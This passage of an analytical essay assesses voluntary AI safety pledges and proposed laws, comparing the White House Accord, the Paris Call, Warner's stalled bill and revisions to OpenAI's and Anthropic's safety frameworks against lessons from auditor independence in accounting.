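A board committee would add more at some companies than at others. OpenAI already has one that can halt a release, which is more than the accord requires. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls the election of every director, so the committee would be independent of management only as long as he allowed it.

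The accord sets no penalty for a breach, but its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Signing also exposes them to slightly more legal risk, because a company that misleads customers about its safeguards may break consumer-protection law, whatever the pledge's legal status. California makes a similar argument in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

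### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, so the outcome does not show how many senators support the bill.

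Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set mandatory technical standards and security controls for developers, and would see each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Under the accord, by contrast, each company decides what counts as a robust control, and no official has a right to see the model or the audit.

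The 45 days would use up more than a third of the closed developers' four-month lead over open-weight models. But the existing voluntary scheme already gives officials up to 30 days with a model, so a company that takes part in full would lose only another 15 days.

The deadline for reporting incidents is surprisingly weak, at twice as long as California allows. OpenAI might only just have met it if it had taken as long as it did to warn Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

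Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer to involve "independent judges". He also wanted any federal law to address the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. That warning has some merit, because the bill Warner was asking the Senate to pass did not yet have a number. Cruz is working on a rival bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Warner considers the rival bill well-intentioned but too focused on reporting incidents after they happen. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he said in The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

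Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the largest share listings in history would restrain themselves if it lowered their share price. This is a better argument than doubting the executives' sincerity, because a chief executive who intends to keep a pledge in September may face different investors, or have a different job, by the following spring.

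### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and AI companies to sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Press reports differ on who signed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as a signatory, but the list from the Canadian prime minister's office does not. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) reproduces that list, which has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society groups. Japan, Britain and the US treasury secretary attended the meeting but are not on the list. Google and Meta are also absent from it, although both had signed the White House Accord.

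The Paris Call does better than the accord on public access to results. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of safety evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). If they do, outsiders could compare models without relying on the companies' descriptions. Developers also promised ways to shut their models down, and governments promised confidential channels for whistle-blowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm.

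On the other questions, the statement is about as weak as the accord. Developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, but only "where appropriate". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from CeSIA, a French safety group, that the text lacks teeth. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement contained neither a timetable nor sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The public repository is the easiest part to check, because anyone can see in a year's time whether it exists and has results from every company that signed.

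### What makes a paid checker independent

Both texts depend on outside evaluators, and the long history of American accounting shows the risk of letting companies hire their own. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000, Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. An Andersen partner who challenged the accounts risked losing the firm $52 million a year, more than half of it for work other than the audit.

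Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay for their own audits, but independent directors rather than managers now hire the auditor and agree the fee. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company they audit, and the partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Compulsory fees fund the board, so an audit firm that dislikes its findings cannot switch to another inspector.

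In 2023, inspectors still found that in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier ones. The inspections have been vulnerable too. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from former board staff. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

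*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that went further than Sarbanes-Oxley. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made the changes together, it is hard to say which mattered most.

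Anthropic's draft federal bill is vaguer about how to keep evaluators independent. It would require them to register with the Commerce Department and would let a developer pay them only if the payment did not affect their independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The payment condition sets a goal but gives no method for reaching it. Accounting and the Gujarat experiment offer methods such as a shared fund, a ban on selling other services to the same client, and a second team that repeats some of the tests.

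Some of these would be harder to use in AI. Few organisations can test a frontier model, so random assignment would draw from a small pool, and an evaluator's staff may hope to work for the developers they assess. An AI evaluator also needs control over what it examines. An accountant who could see only one week of a company's books would refuse to sign them, but after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which seven days METR and Redwood Research examined.

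### Two frameworks at OpenAI

Even a well-checked promise is worth little if the company can quietly change it. A company can delete the promise, as Google did, or weaken it by narrowing a definition or adding an exception. It can also let the document go out of date as the technology changes. OpenAI's safety rules contain examples of added exceptions and outdated text.

In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework, under which it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that holding back achieves less once somebody else has created the danger. But the exception also means that a release by the least careful developer can lead OpenAI to weaken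 its own safeguards.

OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached the "Critical" level. Astra reached that level in August 2026, when the framework was 16 months old and contained no safeguards for it. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would update the framework and slow some of its training in the meantime. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI for this, but argued that a framework rewritten in response to an incident was not serving its purpose.

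In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, its compliance document for California and the EU. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists what is missing.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches "Critical" | OpenAI stops further development until it has suitable safeguards | No equivalent promise |
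| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and stress tests | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | No equivalent duty |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

OpenAI can fairly reply that the older framework remains in force and that the newer one only has to contain what the laws require. But SB 53's penalties apply to breaches of the newer one, so the stronger promises are in the document that is harder to enforce. Any well-advised company would be tempted to do the same. Anyone quoting an OpenAI safety promise therefore needs to check which document it comes from.

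### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the industry's boldest promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. If its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, it would pause training of more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up. The policy set out safety levels, modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter security at each level.

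The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the basic promise but gave the company more room to decide how to test a model and which safeguards were adequate. Anthropic said it had found some requirements too rigid after a year of using the policy. It also admitted to minor breaches, including finishing an evaluation three days late. Few companies volunteer such admissions, and they are decent evidence that someone at Anthropic was checking its conduct against the policy.

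A smaller change in May 2025 deserves more suspicion. Anthropic narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft of model weights by some employees with access to systems that handle them. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The narrower standard may well have been more realistic, since insiders are extremely hard to stop. But when a company weakens a standard shortly before having to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether it did so because of better judgement or to meet a launch date.

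The third version, in February 2026, removed the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the industry should do. It would now consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading AI development and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a detailed risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

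Anthropic's reasons included that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could meet the highest security levels by itself. Its main argument was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

This argument is reasonable, but every developer can use it. If each will stop only when it is ahead, a company that believes it is second has no duty to stop, and in a close race several companies may believe this. The original promise was valuable because it would have applied even when stopping hurt the company. The new version is better in that it gives outsiders risk reports to examine, but it is worse in what it promises.

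Comparing two versions of a company's safety framework takes a few minutes with saved copies of both. The useful details are the words that changed, the reason the company gave, and the date of its next major release. SB 53 helps because it requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

### What restraint has cost

The best argument for pledges is speed. Executives signed the White House Accord 17 days after Dario Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown, while the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had still not reached the House floor. A company can also quickly revise a pledge that proves badly designed, which is an advantage in a field where last year's tests go out of date.

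Pledges can become law as well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote safety frameworks before anyone required them, and California later made large developers publish one and follow it. Legislators had working examples to copy, and companies could hardly claim that the task was impossible. But a pledge can also take the place of a law. Speaking outside the White House on the day of the signing, Johnson praised the accord's internal and external reviews but did not commit Congress to any legislation. Metzinger had warned of this, although for weeks before the accord existed Johnson had already been urging Congress not to hurry.

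A pledge also deserves more credit if keeping it costs money. OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, about seven weeks later. OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. If the withheld model would have added 2 per cent to that, seven weeks without it cost about $190 million, far more than SB 53's maximum fine for a violation.

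Waiting was a substantial sacrifice, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to a promise. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and announced the result the day before its president went to the White House to discuss self-regulation. A model that misbehaves can also lose customers, so a purely commercial company might have waited too. If OpenAI published the failed tests and the passing score, outsiders could judge whether it applied the same standard to the next model.

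Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run to January is harder to judge. Amodei said on 30 November that the company aimed to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

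If Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks, the first appearance of a dangerous capability could be postponed by only an estimated three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, so the eventual training run may start from better methods. Its rivals also keep working, and the date depends on whichever company develops the capability first. If Anthropic were certain to be second, even a long delay would not change that date. The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process, but the true figure would have to be about five times higher to reach two weeks.

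The forecast supports Anthropic's claim that one company can do little by pausing alone. It also makes the pause look better in one respect, because Anthropic made a sacrifice for a benefit that it would mostly share with everyone else. The decision came nine months after the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause, so developers can evidently hold back without having promised to. But nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on the pause, including rivals deciding whether to slow down too.

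The six-week delay will have been worth much more than three days if Anthropic uses it to fix a security flaw that could have let someone steal the new model. When training starts in January, Anthropic could show that it fixed the flaw by publishing what it changed and letting an outside evaluator confirm that the changes work.
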